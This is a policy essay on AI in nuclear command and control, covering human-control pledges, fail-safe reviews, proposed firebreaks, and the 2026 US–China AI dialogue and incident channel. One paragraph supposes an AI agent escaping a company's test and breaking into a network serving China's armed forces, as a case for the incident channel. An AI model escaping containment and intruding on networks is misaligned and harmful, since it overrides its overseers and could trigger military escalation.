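Under the Pentagon's 2012 definition, a person is "in the loop" if a weapon needs a human operator to select and authorise its targets. A person "on the loop" can stop an automated action but doesn't have to approve it. A president who personally ordered a nuclear strike would clearly be in the loop, even if a false warning or bad advice from AI had led to the order.

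AI already supports US nuclear forces. *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* (Kimball, 2026) quotes the commander of those forces as saying in March that AI and machine learning were "now integral" to the command's mission, where they help analyse large streams of data. The remark does not show whether any of this analysis reaches the president during an alert. Paul Dean of the Nuclear Threat Initiative told the Post that the question is how far AI will affect human decisions, not only whether a person makes them.

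Banning AI from nuclear command would remove this influence, but it would also rule out the improvements to early warning that McGuire hopes for. A more useful commitment would list permitted tasks and require checks on each. For example, states could promise to give leaders the original sensor readings and a separate human assessment along with any AI assessment of an attack.

States would still have trouble proving that they kept such a promise. Inspectors can count missiles, but they can't tell from outside a command centre whether an officer questions a computer's advice or merely approves it. An operator could change the software after the inspectors left. A rival allowed to examine the code might also learn how to attack the system. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* acknowledges that limits on AI are difficult to verify and recommends that states also manage the risk by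 restricting their own systems.

SIPRI's *Pragmatic approaches to governance at the AI–nuclear nexus* (2025) finds that national positions are unclear and that states have no common understanding of terms such as "human control". States' promises of human control are therefore declarations of intent more than arms control. They can still have influence inside a government, since an official who objects to an automated system can cite them.

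### Fail-safe reviews

A government can check its own systems without waiting for a treaty. The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI) describes a fail-safe review as a comprehensive, independent and periodic check of whether nuclear systems are safe from accidental, inadvertent or unauthorised use. In its *Cyber Nuclear Fact Sheet* (2022), NTI asked that Congress oversee an American review of this kind and that experts from outside the government take part.

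The organisation now wants every nuclear state to conduct reviews that take AI into account. Earlier reviewers could usually assume that equipment behaved much as its designers intended and that engineers could test it adequately. Both assumptions may fail for AI that developers update often and do not fully understand. Reviewers would also have to look beyond the launch system to intelligence analysis, cyber operations and targeting. They could, for example, follow an exercise warning from the first sensor to the president's briefing and record every point where AI removed, combined or reworded information.

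Reviews would partly fill the gap the promises leave, and a country could benefit from its own review whatever its rivals did. The main difficulty is secrecy, because reviewers from outside the government may not get access to the most important systems, and a rival that never sees the findings has no reason to feel safer. Kimball wants military officials to report regularly on their use of AI in nuclear operations and independent auditors to check that they follow best practice. He also proposes automated "firebreaks" in command systems to block AI-enabled actions that could lead to nuclear escalation. A firebreak would have to recognise such actions correctly, so it would need as much testing as the AI it restrains.

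### Talks between Washington and Beijing

After their summit in September 2026, the United States and China announced a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for reporting AI incidents. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both official texts, which are almost identical except that the White House writes "super intelligence" where Beijing writes "AI". The Trump administration uses "super intelligence" for AI in general, including systems far weaker than the term usually means.

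In November Bessent said the dialogue had begun. Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), from the Russian state news agency, reports that he also expected the two sides to compare methods for testing advanced models before release. Bessent said Trump and Xi agreed at their 19 November meeting in Shenzhen that no major military operation should begin without a person involved. This covers much more than the 2024 sentence on nuclear weapons, but its wording is vaguer, since a commander who pressed one button to start an operation planned and run by AI would be "involved". VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* adds that no written statement from the talks mentioned this agreement. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) cites the Chinese news agency Xinhua, which said only that Xi had called for cooperation to keep AI under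 human control.

On the same day, Trump, Xi and Russian President Vladimir Putin declared that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought". They promised to discuss nuclear risks but set no date, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). Five nuclear powers had used the same words in The White House's *P5 Statement on Preventing Nuclear War and Avoiding Arms Races* (2022), less than two months before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. Repeating the declaration is better than abandoning it, but doing so has not prevented nuclear threats.

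The incident channel could have a more practical effect. Suppose an AI agent escapes from a test at an American company and breaks into a network that also serves China's armed forces. Chinese officers might think an attack had begun. A quick call through the channel could tell them what had happened and how to stop the agent. Paul Triolo, an expert on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that each government would first need rules requiring its companies to report serious incidents, and the two would then have to agree on which incidents to share with each other. The call would also have to be believable, since a government that had attacked on purpose could blame an escaped agent.

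### Whether the two dangers compete for money and attention

Governments do not pay for nuclear weapons and AI safety from one shared fund. Kimball says the nine nuclear states are spending hundreds of billions of dollars to maintain and upgrade their arsenals. If a thorough fail-safe review cost $50 million (a hypothetical figure), that would be 0.05% of $100 billion. A government would not have to take this money from AI alignment research, so refusing to pay for a review would be a choice about priorities.

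Competition is more likely among charities, but a foundation could avoid some of it by funding work that addresses both dangers, such as research on AI in early-warning systems.

Officials' attention is limited too. Vaddi says nuclear specialists were already dealing with delayed weapons programmes and growing threats from Russia and China, and saw little reason to add AI. McGuire thinks the sentence on human control got into the 2022 review almost because defence officials had "bigger fish to fry". Their lack of interest may have helped the promise get through, but it may also explain why so little was done to carry it out. The Nuclear Threat Initiative adds that most developers of advanced AI do not understand nuclear operations, and many nuclear officials do not understand advanced AI. Training more people in both fields would help with either danger.

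### Measures that help with both, and measures that do not

Giving leaders more time to decide would reduce the danger from human mistakes and from faulty AI. The Nuclear Threat Initiative recommended this in 2022 as a response to cyber threats, and Kimball wants nuclear states to move away from plans for prompt retaliation. A president with more time could question an AI summary, though only a country with a secure second-strike capability could easily wait.

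Crisis channels between armed forces also help, because they can be used whatever the cause of a misunderstanding. *China, US hold military maritime safety talks in Shanghai* (2026), from the Chinese state-run newspaper Global Times, reports that the Chinese and US armed forces held talks on crisis communication in Washington in early November and on encounters at sea later that month. Neither meeting was specifically about AI, but a drone that strayed because of a software fault could cause the kind of encounter the two sides discussed.

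Rivals can sometimes share safety technology. According to Klyman and Piliero, the United States shared with the Soviet Union the idea of permissive action links, locks that prevent unauthorised people from using a nuclear weapon. Jason Matheny, a former White House official, has called for an AI equivalent that each side would want the other to have. Tools for detecting faulty sensors might qualify. Better methods for making AI obey its owner are less clear candidates, because they could also make a rival's military AI more effective.

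Other measures do reduce one danger but increase the other. Bombing a data centre to enforce an AI ban could stop a dangerous training run but also start a nuclear war, and the sabotage threatened under MAIM carries a similar risk. Keeping AI out of early-warning systems would prevent new software errors, but false alarms that AI could have caught might go undetected. The effect of chip controls is less clear. They may slow Chinese development and give safety researchers more time, but they may also persuade Chinese leaders that Washington wants a permanent advantage. Washington could reduce that fear by explaining what the controls are for and what would lead it to relax them, though this would be difficult while the president was promising to win the AI race.
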